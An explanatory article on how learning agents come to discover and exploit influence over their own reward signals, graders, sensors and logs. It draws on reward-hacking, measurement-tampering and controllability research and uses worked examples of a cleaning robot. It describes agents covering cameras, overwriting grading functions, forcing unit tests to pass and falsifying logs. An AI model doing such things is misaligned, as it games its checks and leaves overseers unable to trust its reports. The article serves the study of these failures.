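# How learning agents discover their influence over their own reward, evaluators and logs

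## What an agent learns from, and the channels that oversee it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, called an agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. A training program then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used this method for game-playing programs and robots, and now also use it for language models.

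A learning agent has to find out by experience which parts of its surroundings respond to its actions. Those surroundings often include the people and equipment that train and monitor it, such as a camera whose images are used to compute the score, a person who grades the work, or a file that records what happened. A robot that can learn that a door opens when pushed might also learn that a camera's view goes dark when the lens is covered. Researchers have investigated this kind of learning using small simulations, mathematics and large language models, and their results are easier to understand if you know how training works.

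### How reward changes a policy

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text. It then chooses an action using its policy, a rule usually implemented as a neural network. The agent receives a reward and the next observation, and the loop repeats. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

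Some methods first learn a model of the environment, meaning a predictor of what each action will lead to, and then plan with it. Murphy calls these model-based. Model-free methods skip the predictor and adjust the policy, or an estimate of how good each action is, directly from experience. The policy gradient is the model-free method to know here, because developers train language models with versions of it. Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods*, gives its simplest form, an algorithm named REINFORCE:

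θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ ln π(a)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, a for the action taken, π(a) for the probability the policy gave it, and R for the reward that followed. The term ∇ ln π(a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the same action more likely next time. The step size α and the reward R both scale the change.

For example, a cleaning robot might choose each evening between sweeping the floor and covering its own camera. A program checks the camera image and gives a reward of 1 if it shows no mess and 0 if it does. The robot's policy keeps a weight for each option and converts the weights into probabilities, which start at 90% for sweeping and 10% for covering. If the robot covers the camera, it gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.05, the update then raises the weight of covering by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and lowers the weight of sweeping by the same amount.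 The chance of covering the next evening rises from 10% to about 10.8%.

Successful sweeping moves each weight the other way by only 0.005, but it happens more often. Suppose sweeping satisfies the program six times in ten and covering satisfies it every time. Then the average evening moves the gap between the weights by 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 towards covering and by 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0054 towards sweeping, so covering gains. The formula has no terms for floors, cameras or the designers' intentions. Van Roy runs a similar contest between actions that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, and the probability concentrates on the 60% action.

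An action can't earn reward if the agent never tries it, so the agent has to explore. In one simple method that Murphy describes, the agent usually takes its best-known action but takes a random one with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and there are ten actions, the agent takes each one at least 1% of the time. That is often enough to discover a one-action trick such as covering a lens. But if a trick takes five particular actions in a row, and none of them looks good by itself, the chance of finding it is about one in ten billion per attempt. Random exploration is therefore far more likely to find short tricks than long ones, unless the steps along the way also earn reward.

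Rewards often arrive late, too, which makes it hard to tell which actions led to them. This is called the credit assignment problem, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of working out which moves in a game of Go led to the win. REINFORCE deals with the problem crudely, by crediting each action with all the reward that came after it and relying on averages over many episodes to show which actions helped. Language models fit the same scheme. In Van Roy's description, the text so far is the state, the next token (a word or piece of one) is the action, and a reward at the end might depend on whether the answer to a maths problem was right.

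### Where the oversight channels sit

An oversight channel is anything that carries information about the agent's behaviour to the people or programs that train, judge or record it. The main kinds are sensors, graders, reward signals and logs. A robot that cleans an office at night might have all four. A camera on its mast films the floor, and a scoring program counts the messes in the image and writes a reward into memory for the training program to read. Each morning a supervisor watches a few clips and marks them good or bad, and engineers use the marks to correct the scoring program. The robot also writes its movements to a log file, which maintenance staff open when something breaks but which isn't used in training.

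| Channel | In the office | How an action could reach it | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Camera on the mast | Turning it to a wall, covering the lens | Through the image |
| Grader (program) | Scoring program | Hiding dirt where the count misses it, changing the code | Immediate |
| Grader (person) | Supervisor | Blocking the view of a mess, swaying the marks | Delayed, through the corrected program |
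| Reward signal | Number in memory | Writing a different number | Immediate |
| Log | Movement file | Deleting or adding entries | None |

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of the supervisor's row. An agent that was meant to learn to grasp an object from human feedback instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which the evaluator mistook for a grasp.

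Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the agent cannot influence its feedback, as *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out, so it has no need for such a table. Krakovna and colleagues accept this assumption for an agent confined to a simulator but reject it for one acting in the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that even an abstract reward, such as the score of a board game, has to be computed using physical parts such as sensors or transistors, which a broadly capable agent could interfere with.

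In 2018, the risk of an agent tampering with its own reward still looked remote. Leike and colleagues mentioned that a player of Super Mario World can run arbitrary code from inside the game, and so could in theory set a higher score, but they called such examples somewhat contrived. Such examples are less contrived now that language models write software in workspaces that may also hold the tests that grade it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats tools, logs, tests and observation channels as one of the standard places where exploitation happens.

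### Hacking, reward tampering and measurement tampering

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. An agent can do this without tampering with any channel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans may make messes in order to clean them. If it is rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. In both cases the reward is based on an accurate measurement of something other than what the designers wanted.

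*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) distinguishes the proxy reward that the agent receives from the true reward that the designers care about. In its example, a household robot's proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. This creates an opportunity for hacking, because the proxy gives the worse job the higher score.

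Reward tampering is reward hacking that changes the process producing the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) divides it into tampering with the reward function itself, with the feedback that trains the function, and with the function's input. A cleaning robot could tamper with the function by rewriting the scoring program, with the feedback by manipulating its supervisor's marks, and with the input by gluing a picture of a clean floor over its lens.

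*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of 92,761 examples assembled from eleven datasets, uses a narrower definition of tampering. It counts a model as tampering when the model directly modifies the mechanism that computes its reward or verification signal, for instance by overwriting a grading function so that it always returns a pass. The glued picture would fall outside that definition. Because definitions differ, tampering rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

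Measurement tampering means changing sensor readings, test results or records so that an outcome looks good when it is not. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case in which a model whose reward depends on unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, forces the tests to pass without doing the task. The paper considers an agent that subverts several measurements at once, so that no accurate measurement remains to reveal the tampering.

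An action can be measurement tampering, reward tampering, or both. Putting the picture on the lens is both, because it falsifies a reading that feeds the reward. Writing false "swept" entries in the movement log is only measurement tampering, because the log doesn't affect the reward. Writing a large number into the reward's memory location is only reward tampering, because the camera still shows the mess.

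Some acts are hard to classify. The robot has to turn its camera to do its job, so it is unclear when turning it away becomes tampering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats the robot that closes its eyes as a case of imperfect observation, separate from physical interference with the reward. Everitt and Hutter say that an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relation between the scene and the observation beyond the range the designers intended. That seems the better test, but it depends on an intention that appears nowhere in the robot's code or its reward, so anyone who reports tampering has to say first what the permitted range was.

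### Three ways of coming to act on a channel

The robot with two options covered its lens by accident and received a reward, and the update made covering more likely. Reinforcement alone is enough to produce this behaviour, so the robot needs no internal representation of the camera as something that feeds a score. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly describes reward as a signal that strengthens the computations that preceded it. For example, reward for picking up trash strengthens the parts of the network that recognise trash and seek it out.

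The essay also draws the stronger conclusion that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal above all else. The update rule doesn't settle this, because it strengthens whichever computation came before the reward. If that computation predicted the scoring program's response, the rule would strengthen it just as it would strengthen one that recognises trash.

Such a prediction distinguishes an agent that has learned a model of the channel. Either an explicit model of the environment or a feature inside the agent's policy network tracks how the channel responds to an action. A robot with such a model covers the lens because it predicts a blank image and a high score. It could also cover the lens with a new towel, or turn to a wall it has never faced, if the prediction carries over to them.

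The remaining way is through prior knowledge, which mostly language models have. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a large language model has been trained on a lot of text about unit tests, graders and log files. It may look for the test file on its first task, before it has any experience of that file or has been rewarded for finding it.

An agent can learn the same behaviour in more than one of these ways. Prior knowledge can supply the five-step sequence that blind trial would take ten billion attempts to find, and reinforcement can then make the agent repeat it habitually. How an action first arose and what now sustains it are therefore separate questions, and a single experiment may answer only one of them. The training algorithm is a poor guide to either. For example, Murphy notes that policies with a memory can learn to gather information through training across tasks, even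 though they don't explicitly represent uncertainty.

### What evidence would tell them apart

To distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit, psychologists train an animal to act for food and then devalue the food, classically by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) recounts. The animal's behaviour counts as goal-directed if it changes when the outcome loses its value or when the link between action and outcome changes, and as habit if it does not. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that theorists have matched goal-directed control to model-based learning and habit to model-free learning.

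*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) applies the test to machines. The experimenter sets the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. For the robot, it is more useful to change the link between action and score. Engineers could move the scoring to a second camera above the door, switch off the training updates, and let the robot observe that covering its own lens no longer affects the score. If reinforcement alone produced the covering, it should continue at the old rate, because no update has changed the policy. A robot with a learned model should stop covering its lens, and might turn to the camera above the door instead.

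A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. According to *Predictive representations*, long training tends to make behavior habitual, so a robot that keeps covering its lens may still have a good model that no longer guides its actions. In that case, it would help to examine the network for a feature that predicts the score. A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* warns that devaluation tasks are simple and an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. Changing the link in several different ways would make a stronger test than changing it once.

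Timing gives the best evidence for prior knowledge. If an agent acts on a grader before it has had any experience of that grader or any reward for reaching it, it must have started with some relevant knowledge. Comparing two models that differ only in whether their earlier training included text about graders would give even cleaner evidence, but would be expensive. A model's written mention of a grader is weaker evidence, because what it writes may not affect what it does next.

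The unread log lets us distinguish the cases without an experiment. Suppose the robot has two equally good ways of sweeping, one of which corrupts the movement file, and both earn a reward of 1 each time. With the earlier probabilities, the rare method gains 0.1 × 0.09 per evening on average and the common one gains 0.9 × 0.01, so the two gains cancel. The update does not use the log, so it cannot make an action more likely because of that action's effect on the log.

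In a short run, luck can still make an agent favor an action that corrupts its log. When Van Roy compares an action that succeeds 96% of the time with one that succeeds 94% of the time, the action probabilities swing erratically unless the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each new reward. An agent could also learn to corrupt the log because the same action earns reward for another reason, such as a restart that improves the camera image and also wipes the file. In both cases, the action's effect on the log plays no part in why the agent learns it. That effect matters to learning only if someone reads the file and changes the reward because of it, which makes the log one of the channels that affect reward.

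Until then, the agent can discover its influence over the log only through a learned model or prior knowledge. To learn such a model, it must at some point observe the log or something that depends on it. The office robot writes its log file but never reads it back, so its model has no data about the log. It could suspect that the log exists only if earlier training had taught it that machines of its kind keep such files.

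## Experiments on learning which parts of the environment respond to actions

Most experiments on how agents learn what they can influence use video games and grid worlds, where the agent controls a character on a screen. The same methods would apply to a camera or a score if the agent could observe it.

### Which pixels depend on the joystick

Contingency awareness is recognizing that one's own actions affect some of what happens next. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to 1966 work by the psychologist J. S. Watson. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, write that children probably acquire this awareness in early infancy. They add that seeing an effect of one's own action seems to encourage repeating the action, with or without a reward.

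Bellemare and colleagues applied the idea to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In one of them, Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a road full of traffic. The chicken responds to the joystick and the cars do not. The researchers define the contingent region as the set of pixels whose next colour depends on the action:

C(h) = { pixels p : o_a(p) ≠ o_b(p) for some actions a and b }

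Here h is the history of the game so far, and o_a(p) is the colour that pixel p takes next if the player chooses action a. In Freeway the region is a patch around the chicken.

Software that imitates the console can return to a saved moment, so the researchers could try different actions from the same position and compare the images that followed. They used the results to train a classifier that predicts which part of the image depends on the action, without any replaying. For settings where returning to a saved moment is impossible, such as robotics, they trained a model on ordinary play to predict which pixels would change colour. They counted a pixel as contingent on the action if the predictions for two actions differed by more than a threshold. The researchers had to decide how large a difference counts as influence, because no single threshold suited every game. Space Invaders worked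 best with 0.1, while Beam Rider needed 10. On average, this second method found 36% of the contingent pixels, compared with 57% for the method that used saved moments.

The region still showed roughly where the player's character was. Bellemare and colleagues took that location from the saved-moments classifier and gave it to learning agents in 46 games not used for tuning. With one way of describing the screen, the extra information raised scores significantly in 22 games and lowered them in 6. With another, it raised them in 17 and lowered them in 7.

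One of the disappointing results came from the game Asterix, where the researchers think tracking suffered because the agent also controlled the icons that show how many lives remain. Those icons show the agent's status and are not part of the scene it moves through, but a test for contingency does not distinguish between the two.

### Inferring the action from what changed

An inverse dynamics model takes two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. It doesn't need saved moments, because the agent's own record of its actions supplies the correct answers. Choi and colleagues combined such a model with spatial attention, a set of weights over the parts of an image. They divided each game image into a grid of nine by nine squares and computed:

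e(i, j) = MLP([φ_t(i, j) − φ_{t−1}(i, j) ; φ_t(i, j)])

α = sparsemax(MLP(φ_t))

p(action) = softmax(Σ α(i, j) · e(i, j))

In the first line, φ_t(i, j) is a list of numbers describing one square of the image at time t. A small neural network, the MLP, turns the square's change and its present content into a score for each action. In the second line, another small network gives every square a weight. The sparsemax function makes the weights add up to 1 and sets many of them to zero. The last line adds up the weighted scores and converts the sums into probabilities.

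The model receives no labels for the chicken's position. Suppose a player of Freeway presses "up" half the time and otherwise stands still, and one square shows the chicken moving up. That square's scores favour "up" by 4, while a square with a car in it favours neither action. If the chicken's square has all the weight, the model gives "up" a probability of 98%, and the loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is 0.02. If the two squares share the weight equally, the margin shrinks to 2, the probability falls to 88% and the loss rises to 0.13. If the car's square has all the weight, the model gives each action a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it shifts weight to the chicken's square.

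Two extra losses help when this fails. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and ladders, the joystick has no effect in the middle of a jump, so nothing on the screen reveals the action. One loss, on the entropy of the attention weights, spreads them out at such moments to keep the model from becoming confident about an arbitrary square. The other trains the model to predict the action from each square alone, so it can keep learning in an unfamiliar room even while its attention is in the wrong place. In the four games the researchers checked, the agent's estimated location was typically one or two squares from the true one. The error rose when the agent entered a new room and soon fell again.

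The agent used the character's location to explore better. It received a bonus of 1/√n for entering a situation it had encountered n times, which encouraged it to visit unfamiliar places. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, a standard policy-gradient algorithm called A2C scored 13 after 100 million steps without the bonus and 6,635 with it. Using the character's true location, read from the game's memory, gave a similar score of 6,600. In Private Eye, however, the true location gave 24,296 and the learned one 5,316. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus also raised the score of PPO, a stronger algorithm, from 29 to 11,618 after 500 million steps.

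These scores were records in 2018 but no longer are. They didn't measure how much contingency awareness helped by itself, because the definition of a situation also included a label for the room and the reward collected so far.

Recent work uses inverse dynamics to train world models, which predict the results of actions. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) train an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. One loss trains the model to predict the next list from the current list and the action. With this loss alone, the encoder could succeed by giving every image the same numbers, which would be useless. Adding an inverse dynamics loss prevents this because the model must also infer the action from consecutive lists, which it can't do if they are identical.

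The researchers tested the encoder on coloured dots against a white background. When one dot was controlled and another wandered randomly, the encoding varied along two main directions, the number needed to specify the controlled dot's position. It varied along four when two dots were controlled separately, but only two when two dots always moved together.

### Pairing each feature with a policy

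The coupled dots matter for oversight, because a score may always move together with something visible. To treat the two as separate things, an agent needs an action that changes one without the other. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, built a training objective from this idea. They train several features of the image, and for each feature f_k a policy that should change that feature alone. The selectivity of an action a in state s measures how well it does so:

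sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ_j |f_j(s′) − f_j(s)| ]

The state after the action is s′, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose one feature tracks the brightness of a room and another the angle of a door. Flipping the light switch changes the brightness feature by 0.9, and the draught from the robot's arm changes the door feature by 0.1. The switch has a selectivity of 0.9 for brightness. Training raises selectivity by adjusting both the policies and the features. It also requires the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, which discourages the encoder from leaving information out.

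The tests were small. In the first, four actions moved a square around a grid, and the features came to track its horizontal and vertical position. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a fuller account of the method, reports that the method still worked when up to half of the actions were randomly cancelled or replaced. In a harder test with two handwritten digits and eight actions, the features recovered all four coordinates even when the model did not have to redraw the image.

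Suppose the office robot could observe its own score, and covering the lens changed a brightness feature and a score feature by equal amounts. By the same arithmetic, each feature would have a selectivity of only 0.5, whereas a single feature combining them would have a selectivity of 1. This suggests that the objective would favour the combined feature until the robot found an action that changed the score without changing the image. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) is a successor that uses a different training method to recover independently controllable variables from images. It notes, as another limit, that some variables that matter for a task don't respond to actions within one step and some never respond.

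### Effects that take several steps

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, describe an agent with a camera walking past a pond. The ducks, the ripples and the sunlight are exogenous features: they change independently of what the agent does. The agent's position on the path responds to its steps. Writing s for the controllable part of the state, e for the exogenous part and a for the action, the setting assumes:

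P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(e′ | e)

Under this assumption, an inverse dynamics model can safely ignore the ducks. Efroni and colleagues show that it may also ignore things the agent controls. For example, suppose an agent can only move "left" or "right" along a corridor of six rooms, and bumps into a wall at either end. If the model labels the rooms 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, any two successive labels reveal the action, since going from 1 to 2 means "right", going from 1 to 3 means "left", and so on. The model therefore predicts every action perfectly while confusing the first room with the fourth.

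Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, saw this failure on a real robot arm. A one-step model merged three distant positions of the arm. Their remedy, an algorithm named AC-State, predicts the first action on the way to an observation that comes k steps later, with k drawn at random between 1 and a maximum K:

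loss = −log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}) ; k)

The encoder f gives each observation x a label, and among the encoders with the lowest loss, the method picks the one with the fewest labels. In the corridor, an agent that starts in the first room and is in the fourth room three steps later must have begun with "right". If it is in the first room after three steps and chose its actions at random, it began with "left" two times in three. Giving different rooms the same label now makes predictions of the first action worse, so the rooms need separate labels, but labels for the ducks still wouldn't help.

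Lamb and colleagues tested the method on six hours of data from the arm, collected in a room with a television playing, flashing lights and people walking about. The labels recovered the arm's position, and when a network redrew the scene from the labels, the television came out blank. In a simulated house where the camera's height changed at random, the method discarded the height and kept the agent's location.

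The proof that the method finds the whole controllable state relies on strong assumptions. The number of controllable states must be finite, and an action must have the same result each time it is taken in a given controllable state. The policy that collects the data must try every action in every state and must not depend on the exogenous features. The agent must also be able to get from any controllable state to any other, so the guarantee does not cover irreversible changes such as painting over a lens or permanently deleting a file.

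Lamb and colleagues also set K too low, claiming that it need only equal D, the largest number of steps needed to get from one controllable state to another. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) give counterexamples in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*. One is equivalent to a robot that starts at a charging station and can take either a long loop, through the hall and the kitchen and back, or a short one, through the office and back. No trip between two of these places needs more than three steps, so D is 3. For any given number of steps up to three, the robot can have reached only one of the kitchen and the office. After four steps, it could be in the office if it took the long loop first, or in the kitchen if it took the short one first. Training with K = 3 therefore doesn't require the model to tell the two rooms apart, even though the robot controls which one it ends up in.

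Levine and colleagues prove that if any K is enough, then K = 2D² + D is enough, which is 21 steps for this robot. When the states recur at strictly regular intervals, no K is enough. They solve this by adding a second loss, which requires each label and action to determine the next label.

In the office, delays could be much longer. A supervisor records marks in a notebook that the robot can't read, and the marks don't alter the scoring program until the next morning, after the robot has taken perhaps thousands of further actions. A larger K would not be enough, because these methods assume that each observation contains the whole controllable state. The robot would need some memory of what it did the night before.

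### Features that matter but do not respond

An agent often needs to know about things it can't change. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, give the example of a maze, where the walls determine what a step will do. Their encoder therefore produces two groups of numbers, one controllable and one uncontrollable. The next values of the controllable group must be predictable from the current encoding and the action. The next values of the uncontrollable group must be predictable from its current values alone, which keeps out whatever depends on the action. Another loss prevents the encoder from giving all images the same numbers. An extra network learns to predict the uncontrollable group from the controllable one, and training adjusts the encoder to make those predictions fail. In a set of four mazes, the controllable group tracked the agent's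 position, and the uncontrollable group recorded which maze the agent was in.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) also separates out the uncontrollable features that affect what the agent can do. For the office robot, a door that only the staff can lock would be such a feature, but rain on the window would not. The paper shows that training for empowerment, roughly the influence of an agent's actions on what it observes later, yields a representation that omits features like the rain, which the agent can't control and which don't affect what it can do.

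A feature can also matter because it affects the reward. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, sorts features by whether they are controllable (the agent's action changes them) and whether they are relevant (they determine the reward). The experiment tests which kinds of training keep the features in each of the four resulting groups.

The main environment is a stream of 12 by 12 pixel images. A small patch in one corner is either on or off, against a background that changes predictably. The agent's action switches the patch in the controllable conditions, while in the uncontrollable conditions the patch changes at random, with on and off equally likely. In the relevant conditions, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the patch. After training an encoder, Pendharkar checked whether a simple classifier could read the patch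 from the encoding. He counted the feature as kept if the classifier scored 0.75 or more, where chance is 0.50.

| What the encoder learned from | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predicting its own next encoding | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| The same, plus a controllability loss | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
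| Inverse dynamics, with actions that mostly match the relevant patch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Predicting its encoding and the reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Training that uses the reward keeps what is relevant, whether or not the agent controls it. It needs few reward labels, since labeling 2% of the steps raised the score in the last cell to 0.77 and labeling 5% raised it to 1.00. The controllability loss tends to keep what the agent controls, but the evidence is weak because only one of three training runs reached 1.00 and the others stayed near chance, for an average of 0.67. When the encoder was trained only to predict its own encodings, a bigger encoding still did not preserve the uncontrollable, relevant patch. Pendharkar found the same pattern in a second environment, but both environments are tiny and artificial, and he makes no claim about how often the problem occurs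 elsewhere.

### A score that turns out to respond

None of the agents in these experiments could have found an action that changes how its reward is produced. The reward was not part of the scene that the agent searched for features that respond to its actions. Bellemare and colleagues' agents received it as a number alongside each image. Atari games usually show the score on the screen too, but changing those digits would not change the reward. Choi and colleagues included past reward when they counted situations, but their inverse model received only images. Bengio and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues used no reward from the environment, and Pendharkar calculated it by a fixed rule.

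Pendharkar's cells still help to describe what such a discovery would change, though he kept each feature in one cell throughout a run, so the following example is an inference from his results. Suppose a wall panel in the office sets how strict the scoring program is, and the staff change it at random. Sweeping meets the program's standard on 40% of strict evenings and 80% of lenient ones, which averages 60%. For a robot that has never touched the panel, the setting is an uncontrollable, relevant feature that it can only adapt to. One evening the robot's broom hits the panel and switches it to lenient. The panel would always have responded to a push, but the robot's data now contain an example. In the robot's experience, the setting has become controllable, and a plan that begins by pushing the panel earns 0.8 on average, up from 0.6.

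How easily the robot makes this discovery depends on what information its encoder kept. If the encoder learned from reward, it already represented the setting, and the robot could discover the connection from a single push. If the encoder learned only from inverse dynamics under random actions, nothing in its training would have led it to represent the setting before the first push. If the engineers had frozen the encoder by then, it could not learn to represent the setting from that push.

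The robot might also notice the effect through its reward, but that would take longer. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) points out that an agent has difficulty isolating its own contribution to the reward when uncontrollable factors also affect it. If the panel's setting were not visible and rewards were 0 or 1, the robot would need about 40 evenings with a push and 40 without before the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 amounted to two standard errors. A channel with a visible state should therefore be much easier to discover than one that shows only in the reward.

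An ungraded log that the robot can read is controllable but irrelevant to reward. Learning from reward does not train the encoder to represent such a log, but inverse dynamics does. An agent trained partly by inverse dynamics could therefore represent its influence over the log long before that influence affects its reward. If the engineers later began to grade the log, the agent would already have the relevant feature.

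### Untried actions and misleading correlations

If an agent never pushes the panel, its data can't be used to tell whether the panel works. No training objective can make up for that, which is why Lamb and colleagues' proof requires the agent to try every action everywhere. This is hard in practice. They built a maze in which a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start, so the chance of taking ten random steps without a reset was only 1.7%. An agent moving randomly reached no more than a quarter of the maze, while one that used its learned labels to plan trips to rarely visited places reached all of it. Knowing what it controls could likewise lead an agent to an oversight channel sooner than the odds for random exploration suggest.

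Training can also make the data less varied, because a policy concentrates on a few actions as it improves. Choi and colleagues list this among the reasons their inverse model was difficult to train.

A different error arises when a feature correlates with the agent's actions but doesn't respond to them. A good Freeway player moves up when a gap opens in the traffic, so an inverse dynamics model could learn to use the cars' positions to predict the player's action. In Pendharkar's table, inverse dynamics scored 0.52 on the uncontrollable, relevant patch when actions were random, and 1.00 when the agent mostly chose the action that matched the patch. The patch predicted the action because the agent was reacting to it, so anyone using the inverse model to detect influence would have wrongly concluded that the agent controlled the patch.

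Video without recorded actions makes the problem worse. Some systems learn from such video by inferring a "latent action", a compact code for whatever turned one frame into the next. *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains that this code is the only new information available for predicting the next frame, so training pushes it to include background movement too. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, derive the same effect in a simplified linear model. They also show that supervision with true actions makes the codes more consistent across backgrounds.

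The more direct remedy is to choose actions independently of what is going on and see what changes. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses such interventions to test whether the distribution of each observed quantity's future values changes when the agent's action is set from outside. The result for each quantity is a yes or no. The office robot might sweep more on Fridays, when the supervisor also visits, and a passive learner could conclude that sweeping brings the supervisor. If the robot swept on randomly chosen days, the correlation would disappear. The test covers only observed quantities, though, so it can't show whether the robot affects the supervisor's notebook, which is not one of them.

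## Measuring influence, with a worked example of a lamp, a score and a log

An intervention test can show only whether an agent affects something, while information theory can also measure how much. Researchers use such measures to detect influence and to reward agents for having it. These rewards might lead agents to seek influence over the channels used to oversee them.

An example makes the definitions easier to follow. It is an illustration, not an experiment. An agent is in a room with a button and a panel, which starts closed. At each step the agent either presses the button or opens the panel. Four other things in the room behave as follows:

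- A lamp flips between on and off whenever the agent presses, and at no other time.
- A score rises with probability 0.9 after a press and 0.1 otherwise.
- A log file changes only if the agent opens the panel and then presses.
- A clock advances at every step, whatever the agent does.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty has its own measure, entropy, which is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) and comes in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the standard definition of the mutual information between X and Y:

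I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once you know X.

Suppose the agent in the room chooses its next action by tossing a coin. You can't predict whether the lamp will flip, so your uncertainty is 1 bit. Seeing the action removes all of it, so the action and the lamp have 1 bit of mutual information. The score rises half the time overall, so your uncertainty about it is also 1 bit. After you see the action, 0.47 bits of that uncertainty remain, because the score still moves the less likely way one time in ten. The action and the score therefore have 0.53 bits of mutual information. The clock has 0 bits of mutual information with the action because its next reading was never uncertain. The log also has 0 bits, because neither action can change it while the panel is closed.

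Mutual information is the same in both directions, so 0.53 bits is also the most information about the action that an inverse dynamics model could extract from the score alone. The number by itself therefore doesn't show whether the action affected the score or the score affected the action. For this reason, Salge and colleagues base their measure on interventions. In the room, the coin toss is the intervention.

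### Causal action influence

An agent's influence depends on its situation. A robot arm, for example, can move a block only when it is close enough to touch it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute mutual information separately for each situation and each object. They call the result causal action influence:

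C_j(s) = I(S′_j ; A | S = s)

Here, s is the current state of the whole scene, A is the action, and S′_j is the next state of object j. In the room, the agent's influence over the log is 0 bits when the panel is closed and 1 bit when it is open.

The measure describes the situation an agent is in, not the action it takes. If an arm moves away from a block within its reach, Seitzer and colleagues still count the arm as having influence, because another action would have moved the block. Similarly, high influence over a score would show that an agent could have changed the score, but not that it did.

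Two propositions connect the measure to cause and effect. The first is that the action affects object j in state s exactly when the action and the object's next state are statistically dependent in that state. The second is that data from one policy are enough to test for this dependence if the policy gives every action some chance, because dependence under any policy implies dependence under that one.

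Dependence means that at least two actions lead to different results, so any policy that tries both will reveal the difference. If a policy tries every action and the results are always the same, no other policy can reveal a difference. An experimenter can therefore test for influence using random actions, even if the agent normally behaves differently. This proof assumes that the state includes everything relevant, so that nothing hidden affects both the action and the outcome. It also uses true probabilities, which researchers have to estimate in practice.

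Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict the object's next position from the state and the action. The prediction is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. They then draw K random actions and compute:

Ĉ_j(s) = (1/K) Σ_i D_KL( p(s′_j | s, a_i) ‖ (1/K) Σ_k p(s′_j | s, a_k) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula compares the prediction for each action with the average prediction over all actions. If every action leads to the same prediction, the result is 0. For the score in the room, with one press and one opening of the panel, the average predicted probability of a rise is 0.5. The divergence for the press is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. The divergence for the opening is the same, so the estimate is 0.53 bits, as before.

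The researchers tested the measure on a simulated arm that picks up an object and places it elsewhere. They labelled each moment according to whether the arm could reach the object within one step. The measure had an AUC of 0.97, which is the probability that it ranks a random moment with influence above a random moment without. Guessing would give 0.5. An earlier method, which infers influence from a Transformer's attention weights, scored 0.46. Checking whether the arm was touching the object scored 0.79.

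The moments in that test came from an agent in training, and the arm had influence in 45% of them. When the arm moved at random, it had influence in 3.3% of moments, and detection was worse. The measure also gave low values at some moments when the gripper hovered near the object, although the labels were approximate.

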